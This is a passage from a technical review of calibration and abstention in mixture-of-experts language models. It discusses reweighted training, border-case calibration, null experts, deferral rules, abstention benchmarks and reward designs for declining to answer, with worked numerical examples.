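| CIFAR-10H, hard | 0.276 | 0.281 | 0.262 | 0.262 |
| CivilComments, all | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.066 |
| CivilComments, hard | 0.105 | 0.108 | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| PACS, photos | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.026 | 0.027 |
| PACS, art | 0.128 | 0.141 | 0.118 | 0.119 |
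| PACS, cartoons | 0.166 | 0.171 | 0.146 | 0.147 |
| PACS, sketches | 0.217 | 0.183 | 0.189 | 0.190 |

MoCaE helped only a little. On the hard images, the ordinary model averaged 91% confidence but was 64% accurate, and MoCaE reduced the average confidence to 89%. On sketches, MoCaE made calibration slightly worse, presumably because temperatures that suit photos, paintings and cartoons do not suit line drawings.

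The results confirm that calibrating each expert is not enough, but they are weak evidence that blending causes the miscalibration. The single classifier has no experts to blend, and its calibration on the hard images and comments is almost as bad. MoCaE also did no better than one temperature for the whole blend, and it left accuracy unchanged to three decimal places in every test. Separate temperatures can change a blend's top answer if the experts disagree, so these four experts probably gave similar answers most of the time. If so, the experiment was a weak test of the theory, which depends on experts disagreeing. Most of the error looks like the ordinary overconfidence that neural networks show on difficult or unfamiliar inputs.

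### Training on the examples the model gets most wrong

The remedy that Wong and colleagues propose is to train the whole blend on a harder mix of examples. They cannot observe which combinations of weights and predictions will become more common in use. Instead, they give more weight to training examples with a high loss $L_i$, the negative logarithm of the probability the blend gives to the correct answer:

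$$q_i = \frac{e^{\eta L_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta L_j}}, \qquad L_{\text{robust}} = \sum_i q_i L_i$$

The constant $\eta$ is 2 in all the main experiments, which makes an example's weight proportional to $1/p^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer. If the blend gives the correct answers in a batch of three examples probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, the examples get about 1%, 4% and 95% of the total weight. Real batches are less extreme. In a trained CIFAR-10H model, the weights were about as concentrated as if they were spread equally over 93 of the 128 examples. The first 40% of the run uses ordinary training, because every example initially has a high loss for reasons unrelated to routing.

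They also tested a filtered version, which keeps the ordinary average loss over the whole batch and adds the reweighted loss only for selected examples. An example is selected if the blend does worse on it than the best single expert, or if the experts' predictions differ by more than a set amount. The aim is to avoid emphasising images that are blurred, mislabelled or difficult for every expert.

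| Test set | ECE, ordinary | ECE, reweighted | ECE, filtered | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, reweighted | Accuracy, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, all | 0.055 | 0.090 | 0.013 | 92.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10H, hard | 0.281 | 0.074 | 0.122 | 63.7% | 61.2% | 62.4% |
| CivilComments, all | 0.071 | 0.025 | 0.027 | 91.2% | 91.4% | 91.5% |
| CivilComments, hard | 0.108 | 0.037 | 0.040 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 86.9% |
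| PACS, photos | 0.033 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 94.1% | 93.1% | 93.0% |
| PACS, art | 0.141 | 0.088 | 0.075 | 76.7% | 69.2% | 73.2% |
| PACS, cartoons | 0.171 | 0.108 | 0.135 | 73.2% | 72.3% | 71.8% |
| PACS, sketches | 0.183 | 0.033 | 0.065 | 66.7% | 66.6% | 67.0% |

On the hard and shifted sets, reweighting reduced calibration error far more than MoCaE did. On sketches, ECE fell by more than four-fifths and accuracy barely dropped. But on art paintings, the fully reweighted model's accuracy was 7.5 points lower, and on CIFAR-10H as a whole, both accuracy and calibration got worse.

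The overall ECE on CIFAR-10H rose because the model became underconfident. On images that people found easy, its average confidence was 82% and its accuracy 93%. The objective encourages this because its reweighting exaggerates the exceptions. In a large batch of identical cases where one answer is right 90% of the time, $L_{\text{robust}}$ is lowest when the model assigns that answer a probability of about 62%. Calibrated probabilities therefore do not minimise this loss, and the good calibration on hard inputs comes partly from errors in opposite directions cancelling out.

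But a general loss of confidence cannot explain the whole improvement, because the reweighted model's confidence also responds more to difficulty. Its average confidence fell from 82% on easy images to 63% on hard ones, while the ordinary model's fell from 98% to 91%. When the researchers corrected the reweighted model's underconfidence with a fitted temperature, its overall ECE fell to 0.036 and its ECE on hard images rose to 0.115, still less than half the ordinary model's 0.262 after the same correction.

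The filtered version gave the best overall calibration on CIFAR-10H and lost less accuracy on art, but it is less clear that the filter caused this. The blend's probability for the correct answer is an average of the experts' probabilities, so it can never exceed the best expert's. The filter counts the blend as worse than the best expert if their losses differ by just one millionth, so it will select nearly every example on which the experts differ, except those the model already predicts almost perfectly. The ordinary loss over the whole batch, which the full version lacks, may account for much of the difference.

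Wong and colleagues also did not apply the reweighting to a single classifier, which would have been an important control. The reweighting acts on the final loss, so it does not need experts and might have helped a model without a router just as much.

They do prove a guarantee for the reweighted loss. After a change in the mix of inputs, the average loss is at most

$$L_{\text{robust}} + \frac{1}{\eta}\,D_{\text{KL}}(\text{use} \,\|\, \text{training})$$

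where the second term measures how far the new mix departs from the old one. If border cases go from 1% of inputs in training to half of them in use, and nothing else changes, this term adds 0.81 to the bound. Guessing between two answers costs only 0.69, so for a yes-or-no question the guarantee would be empty. For border cases that never appeared in training, the second term is infinite and the bound gives no protection at all.

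The three datasets also differ in how much they resemble TEE. The hard CIFAR-10H images are ambiguous even to people, whereas a border case has a clear answer for anyone who knows the right field. PACS changes an object's appearance but keeps its meaning, which is the reverse of a border case. CivilComments is the closest match because group names can appear in both abusive and harmless comments, so shared vocabulary misleads the classifier. On comments that mention such groups, reweighting cut the ECE by about two-thirds without reducing accuracy. This is the most encouraging result for TEE, but the average includes abusive comments and obviously harmless ones, so it does not show how many confident false alarms disappeared.

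Wong and colleagues expect the problem to persist in large models and perhaps to grow, since more experts allow more combinations. They have not tested this. The fully reweighted loss could be applied to a large language model without changes, but the filter requires each expert to make its own prediction.

### Training experts on made-up border cases

Mars proposes a more direct approach, boundary-aware calibration, which trains each expert on the limits of its domain. Developers would write questions that share an expert's vocabulary but need different reasoning, and train the expert to spread its probability over many answers to them. For a computer science expert, these questions would concern biological neural networks, social networks and fishing nets. Mars suggests finding suitable questions by working through a taxonomy of domains to locate their borders, or by searching for inputs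 that the current router routes confidently but wrongly.

Mars contrasts this with existing methods that penalise confidence on all inputs. The proposal has no formula, but for an expert that chooses between $C$ answers, a natural version is

$$L = \underbrace{-\log p(y \mid x)}_{\text{ordinary questions}} + \lambda\, \underbrace{D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(u \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid \tilde x)\bigr)}_{\text{border cases}}$$

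where $\tilde x$ is a made-up border case, $u$ gives every answer the same probability and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With four answers, an expert that gives one of them 91% and the others 3% each has a penalty of 1.27. The penalty is zero if it gives 25% to each.

If this worked, the trawl questions would no longer share a confidence level with questions about computer networks, as they do with calibration alone. Receiving more trawl questions would then not change the accuracy of the answers the expert gives with 90% confidence, and the one-expert guarantee would cover them.

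In a blend, flattening one expert can even change the answer. Suppose the router gives a networking expert a weight of 0.9 and a fishing expert 0.1, and the question has two possible answers:

| | Networking expert: "throughput", "trawl" | Fishing expert: "throughput", "trawl" | Blend: "throughput", "trawl" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on border cases | 95%, 5% | 5%, 95% | 86%, 14% |
| After | 50%, 50% | 5%, 95% | 45.5%, 54.5% |

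The router is as wrong as before, but the networking expert's prediction no longer dominates the fishing expert's in the combined output. For a coverage-induced error, flattening every expert's output distribution would give the combined prediction low confidence, and the system could decline to answer.

The proposal is harder to apply to a model that writes text. If an expert spread its probability evenly over all possible next words, the result would be nonsense. Developers would instead have to train the model to express doubt in ordinary words, ask what the question means, or give a separate estimate of its confidence. Experts in an ordinary MoE layer have no predictions to flatten, so developers could apply this training only to the model as a whole, as they could with a dense model.

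It also depends on whether the expert can distinguish the two kinds of question. If earlier layers represent the two alike, training the expert to be less confident about trawls will also lower its confidence about networks. Mars accepts a similar trade-off and calls for research on training that gives up some performance inside a domain to improve recognition of its borders. It is unknown how much performance this would lose, or whether an expert trained on fishing nets and social networks would also become less confident at borders left out of its training.

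Mars also warns about fine-tuning, citing earlier work in which fine-tuning a whole network gave about 2% higher accuracy on familiar data than training only its last layer, but 7% lower accuracy on unfamiliar data. Training an expert further on its own subject could therefore weaken the ability that boundary-aware calibration is supposed to strengthen. Mars argues that even perfectly calibrated experts would not be enough, because the router would still struggle to choose between similar domains.

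### What unrelated data does for calibration

Mars has not tested boundary-aware calibration. The closest large experiment used images and much cruder foreign examples. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks, from recognising animals to grading eye disease, and tested them under realistic changes such as a new hospital scanner. They compared calibrators, functions that adjust a trained model's confidence. Some used only familiar images, and others also used photographs of textures unrelated to the task.

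On all eight tasks, the calibrators that used texture images were the most robust to changes in the data. Ordinary temperature scaling with textures added did at least as well as a method designed to handle such changes. About one texture image for every ten familiar images was a suitable ratio. The benefit did not depend on whether the textures resembled the task's images, so even calibrators for medical scans improved.

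This supports showing a system inputs from outside its domain, but the mechanism is probably different from the one Mars has in mind. Temperature scaling applies the same number to every input, so it can learn how confident to be overall but not where a domain ends. Texture images therefore most likely helped by making the model more cautious about everything, which would also explain why the same calibrators did worse on familiar data in several tasks. A calibrator that lowers all confidence by the same rule would still give a trawl question as much confidence as a networking question that the model processes in the same way.

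The advice also changed when Roschewitz and colleagues averaged the predictions of three models. Adding textures then often made calibration worse on both familiar and changed data. Calibrating each model on familiar data before averaging worked best on changed data, although averaging first often worked better on familiar data.

Calibrating the members first helped the ensembles of Roschewitz and colleagues under distribution shift, but in the experiments by Wong and colleagues, applying the temperatures before or after blending made no difference. Roschewitz and colleagues drew their ensembles at random from separately trained models, including models with different architectures, and did not use a router, whereas the four experts of Wong and colleagues shared almost the whole network. Separate calibration may matter more when the members differ substantially, as they do in models such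 as FlexOlmo, but neither study tested such a model.

### Using the router's confidence

Other methods leave the experts' predictions alone and work with the confidence of the router. Li, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts*, pass the routing score into the selected expert. Inside each expert, small gates control how much of each internal signal gets through. A gate with input $z$ outputs $z\,\sigma(\kappa z)$, where $\sigma$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the gate opens. Standard models fix $\kappa$ at 1. The new method computes it from the expert's routing score $s$:

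$$\kappa = 3^{\tanh(\alpha s + b)}$$

Each gate learns its own $\alpha$ and $b$, and $\kappa$ stays between 1/3 and 3. In one layer the researchers examined, the average size of $\alpha$ was about 0.05 at the end of training. With a typical score of 2.5, the score alone would move $\kappa$ from 1 to about 1.15 or 0.87.

TEE uses the raw score, which, unlike the gate weights, drops when every expert fits badly. An expert that receives this score could therefore in principle respond to a poor fit.

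The experiments did not test for such a response. They measured the average score on 22 general benchmarks for small models of eight sizes, each trained three times. The method raised the average by 0.5 to 1.0 points in seven sizes and lowered it by 0.2 in the eighth, and it made the largest standard MoE model 3.5% slower to run. The gain for any one size is about as large as the variation between training runs, though the pattern across sizes suggests a small real benefit. The study did not measure calibration, and "confidence" here means only a high routing score. A token sent to the wrong expert with a high score would get the same gates as a correctly routed token with the same score.

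Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional-Level Uncertainty Quantification for Calibrated Fine-Tuning on LLMs*, train the router's confidence to match whether the answer is right. Their method, UQ4CT, adds small LoRA experts to a dense language model and runs two at a time. Let $c(x)$ be the weight the router gives to its selected experts, averaged over all the tokens and layers for a question. (The paper's formula averages whole lists of weights without explaining how they become one number, so this is the most natural reading.) Training adds the term

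$$L_{\text{cal}} = \bigl(\mathbf{1}[\text{answer is right}] - c(x)\bigr)^2$$

If $c(x)$ is 0.8, the penalty is 0.04 when the answer is right and 0.64 when it is wrong. The penalty pushes the router to spread its weight more widely after wrong answers and to concentrate it after right ones. Unlike the load-balancing losses, the penalty depends on the correct answer.

On five sets of questions, UQ4CT reduced the ECE of the language model Llama-2-7B compared with the same LoRA experts without the extra term. The largest reduction was on OpenBookQA, from 0.129 to 0.050, with accuracy slightly higher at 77.3%. Accuracy fell by just over a point on two of the other sets. With another model, Mistral-7B, UQ4CT had the lowest ECE of all the methods tested on four of the five sets. Unlike Li and Wicker in their tests of Variational Routing, Niu and colleagues also reported calibration on new subjects.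 They trained the model on OpenBookQA's elementary science and tested it on other fields:

| Test questions | Accuracy, UQ4CT | ECE without the term | ECE, UQ4CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 65.8% | 0.145 | 0.065 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 58.8% | 0.190 | 0.089 |
| Computer science | 36.2% | 0.264 | 0.196 |
| Engineering | 34.1% | 0.337 | 0.231 |
| Law | 35.8% | 0.303 | 0.259 |
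| Health | 40.0% | 0.283 | 0.219 |

UQ4CT more than halved the expected calibration error (ECE) on the other school science questions, but reduced it by only 15% to 31% in the four distant fields. The model got 36% of the law questions right, and if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence in its law answers was about 62%. UQ4CT had the lowest ECE of the six methods in every field, but the model was still much too confident outside the subject it had trained on.

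These distant subjects do not test border cases, but the method might help there too, because it learns from the model's own mistakes. If the training data included made-up border cases with known answers, every confident error on them would train the router to spread its weights more evenly. Niu and colleagues included no such questions, and they point out that the method needs answers that a program can check, which rules out most ordinary conversation.

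## Can the model decline when no expert fits?

When no expert can answer a question, the system should decline or get help, but a standard MoE layer can do neither. Some newer layers let a token skip the experts, which saves computation but doesn't stop the model from answering. The decision to decline or get help has to come from the system as a whole. Language models often answer questions they should decline, though in one recent experiment training cut wrong answers to hard maths problems by almost nine-tenths while modestly reducing correct ones.

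### Why a router cannot select nothing

Top-k routing always selects $k$ experts and, as the toy layer in the first section showed, their gate weights stay the same if every score drops by the same number $c$. The reason is that a common factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{s_i - c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j - c}} = \frac{e^{-c}\,e^{s_i}}{e^{-c}\sum_j e^{s_j}} = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 therefore give the same weights as scores of −8, −9 and −10.

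Some routers use a sigmoid instead, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 without reference to the others. Many designs then rescale the results to add up to one:

| Scores | Softmax | Sigmoid | Sigmoid, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.88, 0.73, 0.50 | 0.42, 0.35, 0.24 |
| −8, −9, −10 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.0003, 0.0001, 0.00005 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |

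Without rescaling, three badly fitting experts add almost nothing to the layer's output, which is close to selecting no experts. Rescaling restores them to full strength. The rescaled weights still depend slightly on the overall level of the scores, but in an unhelpful direction, since low scores give more lopsided weights than high ones. For very negative scores, a sigmoid is nearly the same as an exponential, so the rescaled weights are nearly those of a softmax. An operator who wanted to know when no expert fits would have to read the scores before rescaling.

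In expert-choice routing, a token can be left without any expert because each expert selects the tokens it will process (*The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, 2026). But every expert fills its quota from the batch, however poorly the tokens suit it. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (Kilian, Mkrtchyan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the selection also depends on later tokens, which a model doesn't have while it is writing.

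### A penalty on confident routing at low scores

Mars proposes a coverage term, a training penalty on confident routing when every expert's score falls below a threshold $\tau$. The proposal gives no formula, but a simple version is

$$L_{\text{coverage}}(x) = \mathbf{1}\bigl[\max_i s_i < \tau\bigr]\left(1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log N}\right)$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the softmax weights over all $N$ experts. With three experts and $\tau = 0$, it gives these penalties:

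| Scores | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0 |
| −8, −9, −10 | 0.24 |
| −8, −12, −12 | 0.84 |
| −8, −8, −8 | 0 |

A router trained this way would spread its weight more evenly across experts when all the scores are low, and another part of the system could treat the flat weights as a sign of a coverage gap. The term does not let the layer decline, because the same number of experts still run, with more equal weights.

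The threshold is the weakest part of the idea. A softmax ignores the overall level of the scores, so the main training loss does not push that level to reflect how well the experts fit. Adding 10 to every score could avoid the penalty without changing the routing. Gradient descent would not raise the scores this way under the formula above, which has a sharp step at $\tau$, but it would with a smoother threshold. A sigmoid router without rescaling would suit the term better, because the level of its scores changes the layer's output and the main loss therefore constrains it.

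Developers would also need training inputs that no expert suits, and ordinary training text contains few of these because the experts learned from it. The scores might not be low on the cases that matter. In Mars's example of a coverage gap, the question about market platforms, the shared vocabulary could raise the networking expert's score above $\tau$, so the penalty would not apply.

### Experts that do nothing

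A more practical approach is to add "none" to the list of experts. *AdaMoE* (Zeng, Miao and colleagues, 2024) adds null experts, which output zero and require no computation, and increases $k$ so that the router can send each token to a mix of real and null experts. It then rescales the gate weights over the real experts only. A token routed only to null experts bypasses the layer.

Kilian and colleagues show that the null expert's score works as a threshold. Suppose a layer selects two experts and has two copies of a null expert, both with a score of 0.5. If the real experts score 2, 1 and 0, the top two run. If they score 2, 0 and −1, only one runs, and if they score −8, −9 and −10, none does. Softmax ignores the overall level of the scores, but that no longer matters because each real expert's score is compared with the null score. The router also computes the null score from the token,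 so the threshold can differ from one token to the next.

*MoE++* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses three kinds of expert that need little computation: one outputs zero, one copies its input and one mixes the input with a learned constant. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025) describes the largest published example, a 560-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Meituan whose extra experts return their input unchanged.

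| Study | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Fine-tuned Mixtral | Average accuracy on six benchmarks up from 84.6% to 85.4%, with 15% less computation |
| Jin and colleagues | 7 billion parameters, trained from scratch | Average score on nine benchmarks up from 52.3 to 53.1, with the experts processing 28% more tokens per second |
| Meituan LongCat Team | LongCat-Flash | Between 18.6 and 31.3 billion parameters active per token |
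| Kilian and colleagues | Image-and-text model with 18 billion parameters | Higher scores in all four groups of tasks (for counting, 71.9 against 69.8) at the same average computation |

These savings are useful, but they come mostly from easy tokens. In the first layer of LongCat-Flash, function words, numbers and punctuation activate the fewest real experts. In Kilian and colleagues' models, image tokens make up 74% of all tokens but receive as little as 36% of the experts' computation. Jin and colleagues found that simpler tasks use the zero expert more. By contrast, the verb "touch" activated an average of 1.77 real experts out of a possible 2.

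Jin and colleagues come closest to using null experts for tokens that no real expert fits. They suggest that a token poorly aligned with all the existing experts may benefit from bypassing the layer, but their experiments measure average performance and do not examine such tokens separately. In principle, training favours a null expert wherever the real ones would barely improve the prediction. This could happen with a comma that any model would predict or an obscure fact that none of the experts has learned, so a count of null selections would not distinguish the two cases.

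The balancing loss also makes it harder to interpret a null-expert selection as a sign that no expert fits. Kilian and colleagues set the loss so that about half of all selections go to null experts, because benchmark scores were best at around that level. The loss would push selections toward that share even if the model's experts suited every token perfectly.

### The answer continues without the experts

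Skipping the experts does not interrupt the model, because each layer adds its output to the representation it received. This route around the experts is the residual path. With input $x$ and expert output $h$, the next part of the network receives

$$x' = x + h$$

In the toy layer from the first section, $x$ is (1, 2) and $h$ is about (2.5, 0.8), so $x'$ is about (3.5, 2.8). If null experts that output zero took both places, $h$ would be zero and the representation would stay at (1, 2). Experts that return their input would only lengthen that vector. In either case, any shared experts in the layer and the rest of the network would still run.

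After the last layer, the model applies another softmax to its scores for every token in the vocabulary. The same cancellation happens there, so however low the scores are, the probabilities add up to one and the model writes something. It can decline only by writing something like "I don't know", and training has to make those words more likely than the start of an answer. If every layer skipped its experts on the fishing question, the paragraph on throughput might get worse, but it would not turn into a refusal.

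An operator could still record null selections and use them as a warning. The studies above mainly measure how null experts affect accuracy, training loss and computation, so they don't show whether such a warning would work.

### When declining is worth more than answering

A system that can decline needs a rule for when to do so. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give the standard one. Let a right answer earn 1 point, declining earn 0 and a wrong answer cost $L$ points. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p - L(1-p)$, which is above zero only if

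$$p > t = \frac{L}{1 + L}$$

If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the threshold $t$ is 75%. The expected score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 at 80% confidence, so the system should answer, and 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 at 70%, so it should decline. With no penalty for errors, the threshold is zero and guessing is always worthwhile. A penalty of 9 points raises the threshold to 90%.

The rule depends on how accurate the expert's probabilities are. In the previous section's example, the networking expert was 90% confident on all 1,200 questions but got only 900 right, and it got all 200 questions about trawl nets wrong. With a penalty of 3, the system would follow the rule and answer all 1,200. It would earn 900 − 300 = 600 points on the ordinary questions and lose 600 on the trawl questions, for a total of zero, the same as if it had answered nothing. Raising the threshold to 95% would remove the errors, but the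 system would then decline every ordinary question too.

### Choosing someone else to answer

Declining is often a poor outcome for the user, and another system or a person may know the answer. "Learning to defer" methods train a selector to choose, for each question, whether to answer it or hand it over. The literature calls the possible recipients "experts", but "candidates" is clearer here because they are whole models or people.

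If candidate $j$ has a probability $a_j(x)$ of answering question $x$ correctly and costs $c_j$ to consult, the expected value of choosing that candidate is

$$v_j(x) = a_j(x) - L\,\bigl(1 - a_j(x)\bigr) - c_j$$

The system picks the candidate with the highest value, and declines if all the values are negative. It has to estimate $a_j$, usually from a record of which candidates answered earlier questions correctly. Suppose that $L$ is 3 and the question is about a trawl net:

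| Candidate | Estimated accuracy | Cost | Estimated value | True accuracy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networking model | 95% | 0 | 0.80 | 5% | −2.80 |
| Fishing model | 85% | 0 | 0.40 | 85% | 0.40 |
| Human specialist | 98% | 0.60 | 0.32 | 98% | 0.32 |

The system sends the question to the networking model, although two better candidates are available. This is the same error that TEE predicts inside an MoE model, but here it occurs in the selector. Badly overestimating one candidate is enough to cause it, even if the other two estimates are accurate.

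Adding candidates can make the system more likely to answer when it should decline. Suppose five candidates are each right 70% of the time, and the estimates of their accuracy scatter around 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the five estimates will average about 82%. With a 75% threshold, the system would usually answer, even though each candidate's true accuracy is too low. Choosing the candidate with the highest estimate favours candidates that the system has overrated. The estimates therefore have to be right for the questions each candidate receives, which is harder to achieve than being right on average.

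### A small classifier for gaps and border cases

Mars's main proposal for coverage-induced errors is a meta-expert that would judge whether the system is competent to answer a question, but would not answer it. Its input would be either a representation of the question or the candidate experts' outputs joined together, and developers would train it on examples labeled for domain membership, border cases and coverage gaps. If it rated the system's competence low, the system could decline, ask for more context or pass the question to a generalist. Mars also proposes combining this rating with disagreement between the experts, and recommends frequent abstention in medicine, law and finance.

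If the meta-expert receives only a representation of the question, that representation may place the trawl net among computer networks, and the meta-expert will make the same mistake as the router. The experts' outputs contain more information, since a paragraph about bandwidth looks odd beside a conversation about trawling, but using them requires experts that can each answer alone, as in FlexOlmo. Labels are also difficult to obtain, because someone has to collect questions on subjects the system has not learned, and there is no limit to the number of such subjects.

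Mars predicts that a meta-expert would beat a simple confidence threshold by a wide margin but reports no test. Whether it would be worth having depends partly on how rare border cases are. Take 10,000 questions and a meta-expert that catches 80% of border cases and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary questions. Suppose that the system gets 90% of ordinary questions right and every border case wrong, and that an error costs 3 points. Each ordinary question it declines then loses 0.6 points on average:

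| | Border cases are 2% of questions | Border cases are 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Border cases declined | 160 of 200 | 80 of 100 |
| Ordinary questions declined | 490 of 9,800 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Points saved on border cases | 480 | 240 |
| Points lost on ordinary questions | 294 | 297 |
| Net effect | +186 | −57 |

In both columns, the system should have at least tried to answer most of the questions it declines. At 1%, a detector that sounds quite accurate does more harm than good.

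### Routing by confidence to retrieval, a larger model or a person

Nandakishor M (2025), in *Confidence-Aware Routing for Large Language Model Reliability Enhancement*, tested something like a meta-expert with several fallbacks. The system scores each question before the model writes anything. It combines three signals from the model's internal representations: their match with the output of a separate text-embedding model, how far they settle down in the later layers, and the verdict of a small trained network. The score determines what happens next:

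| Score | Action |
|---|---|
| 0.75 or above | The model answers |
| 0.55 to 0.75 | The model answers with the help of retrieved documents |
| 0.35 to 0.55 | A larger model answers |
| Below 0.35 | A person reviews the question |

On general-knowledge questions, the selective system caught 74% of hallucinations, compared with 42% for the baseline, and wrongly flagged 9% of correct responses. Retrieving documents for every question did almost as well, catching 71% and wrongly flagging 8%, but it used 2.8 times the baseline's resources, compared with 1.6 times for the selective system. The selective system therefore improves on constant retrieval more in resource use than in detection.

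These figures are weak evidence about larger systems. The model has 360 million parameters, and Nandakishor M trained the confidence signals on 72 examples. The training data labelled factual and technical questions as high confidence and questions about personal details or the future as low confidence. The system may therefore have learned which kinds of question sound answerable. The paper also reports a recall of 80% for the full system in one place and a detection rate of 74% in another, although both terms normally mean the share of hallucinations caught.

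The fishing question would be a hard case for this design. It sounds technical, and technical questions such as "explain machine learning" scored above 0.80, so the model would probably answer without help. Even if the question reached the second tier, retrieval might not prevent a wrong answer, because a search for "net", "load" and "handle" could easily return pages on computer networks.

### How often language models decline when they should

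Researchers have measured abstention far more thoroughly in whole language models than in routers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out necessary information. For example, one question gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, but doesn't state the dog's weight.

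The main measure was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. It ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Larger versions of Llama were hardly any better than small ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning did 24% worse on average than the models they came from, even in maths and science. They often invented the missing information. Their reasoning contained more expressions of doubt, but their final answers were still definite.

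*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models fail to decline problems even when their internal states indicate that no solution exists. There is some evidence that reasoning need not have this effect. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewarding economical reasoning during training makes such models better at abstaining.

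In tests by Kirichenko and colleagues, a system prompt that described when to abstain improved recall. It seemed to make the models wrongly decline few extra questions, because precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, was generally high and the prompt did not reduce it much. But precision would be lower in everyday use, where far fewer questions are unanswerable. The scoring is also imperfect, since the language model that judged whether a response was an abstention agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

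Unanswerable questions differ from both kinds of TEE. The question about the trawl net has a good answer, and so does the one about market platforms. The difficulty lies in what a particular model knows. Several later works address this distinction:

- *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) finds that a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, but barely separates questions it got wrong from questions nobody could answer. One threshold on confidence therefore cannot tell a system which kind of problem it has.
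- *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for classifying the question in the same way for every model, and tests whether a model can recognise why it in particular cannot answer.
- *PhantomBench* (2026) asks about concepts that do not exist, and finds that behaviour on these predicts behaviour on real but rare concepts. This may be the closest available test of a coverage gap.
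- *EARS* (2026) deals with specialised agents that work together, and points out that a request can be unanswerable because of the constraints of a specific system, which artificial test questions may miss.

None of the four descriptions matches a border case. In a border case, familiar words lead the model to the wrong subject, whereas an invented concept should at least look unfamiliar.

### Tests that reward guessing

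Models may abstain poorly because developers select them using tests that reward guessing over abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". This is the threshold rule with $L = 0$, so the best strategy is to guess every time, and a model that abstains when unsure will score below an otherwise identical model that guesses.

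Two of the paper's examples involve MoE models. DeepSeek-V3, told to give the first author's birthday only if it knew it, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Llama 4 Scout, which has 16 experts per MoE layer, made up a title and year for his dissertation. ChatGPT did the same, so the examples do not suggest that MoE models are worse.

In the later article, Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question would help. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 4,326 factual questions and told them how wrong answers and abstentions would be scored. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right.

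They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers conflict. On the ordinary test, this reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer judged on accuracy would have reason to leave it out. When the questions stated the penalty, the safeguard raised every model's score. It would help less against TEE, because a model that mistakes the net for a computer network will probably do so both times.

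### Training a model to decline

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, built abstention into the training reward. A right answer earns 1, declining earns $c$ and a wrong answer earns 0. The best policy is then to answer when the chance of being right exceeds $c$, which is another form of the same threshold rule.

This reward often failed with standard reinforcement learning. Two common algorithms each trained a maze-solving agent that could either reach a goal or retreat to a safe square that was easier to get to. When the reward for retreating was 0.4, both agents soon learned to retreat every time and stopped solving mazes. When it was 0.1, one of the agents almost never retreated.

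The collapse happens because an outcome that has become rare has almost no effect on the training signal. Let $p_S$, $p_F$ and $p_E$ be the probabilities of success, fallback and error, and suppose that a softmax produces them from three adjustable scores. The slope of the average reward $J$ with respect to the success score is $p_S(1 - J)$. If the agent retreats 99.8% of the time, succeeds 0.1% of the time and $c$ is 0.4, the slope is only about 0.0006. Arora and colleagues instead maximise

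$$(1 - c)\log p_S + c \log(1 - p_E)$$

The logarithm gives more weight to rare successes. In the same situation, the slope is about 0.6, a thousand times larger, so training can recover.

They used this objective to train two small language models on maths problems, with an instruction in each prompt setting the level of caution. On AIME competition problems, the most cautious setting ($c = 0.8$) reduced the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points. If the model trained with the ordinary reward always gave an answer, it was right on 20.9% of the problems, so the cautious setting lost about 15% of those successes. This is the clearest figure available for how many correct answers are lost by declining, and for many uses the reduction in errors would justify the loss.

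The cautious model was still too confident. On the same assumption, it got 17.8% of the problems right and 8.9% wrong, so only two-thirds of its answers were correct. A model that followed the 80% threshold properly would have got more than 80% of its answers right.

Little of this evidence comes from MoE models, as the table shows. The table is based on the developers' published descriptions, and several commercial developers do not disclose their designs.

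| Study | Known MoE models | Does the method use an MoE router? |
|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro; the open models are dense | No |
| Kalai and colleagues (penalty test) | Gemini 3 Pro | No |
| Arora and colleagues | None | No |
| Nandakishor M | None | No |

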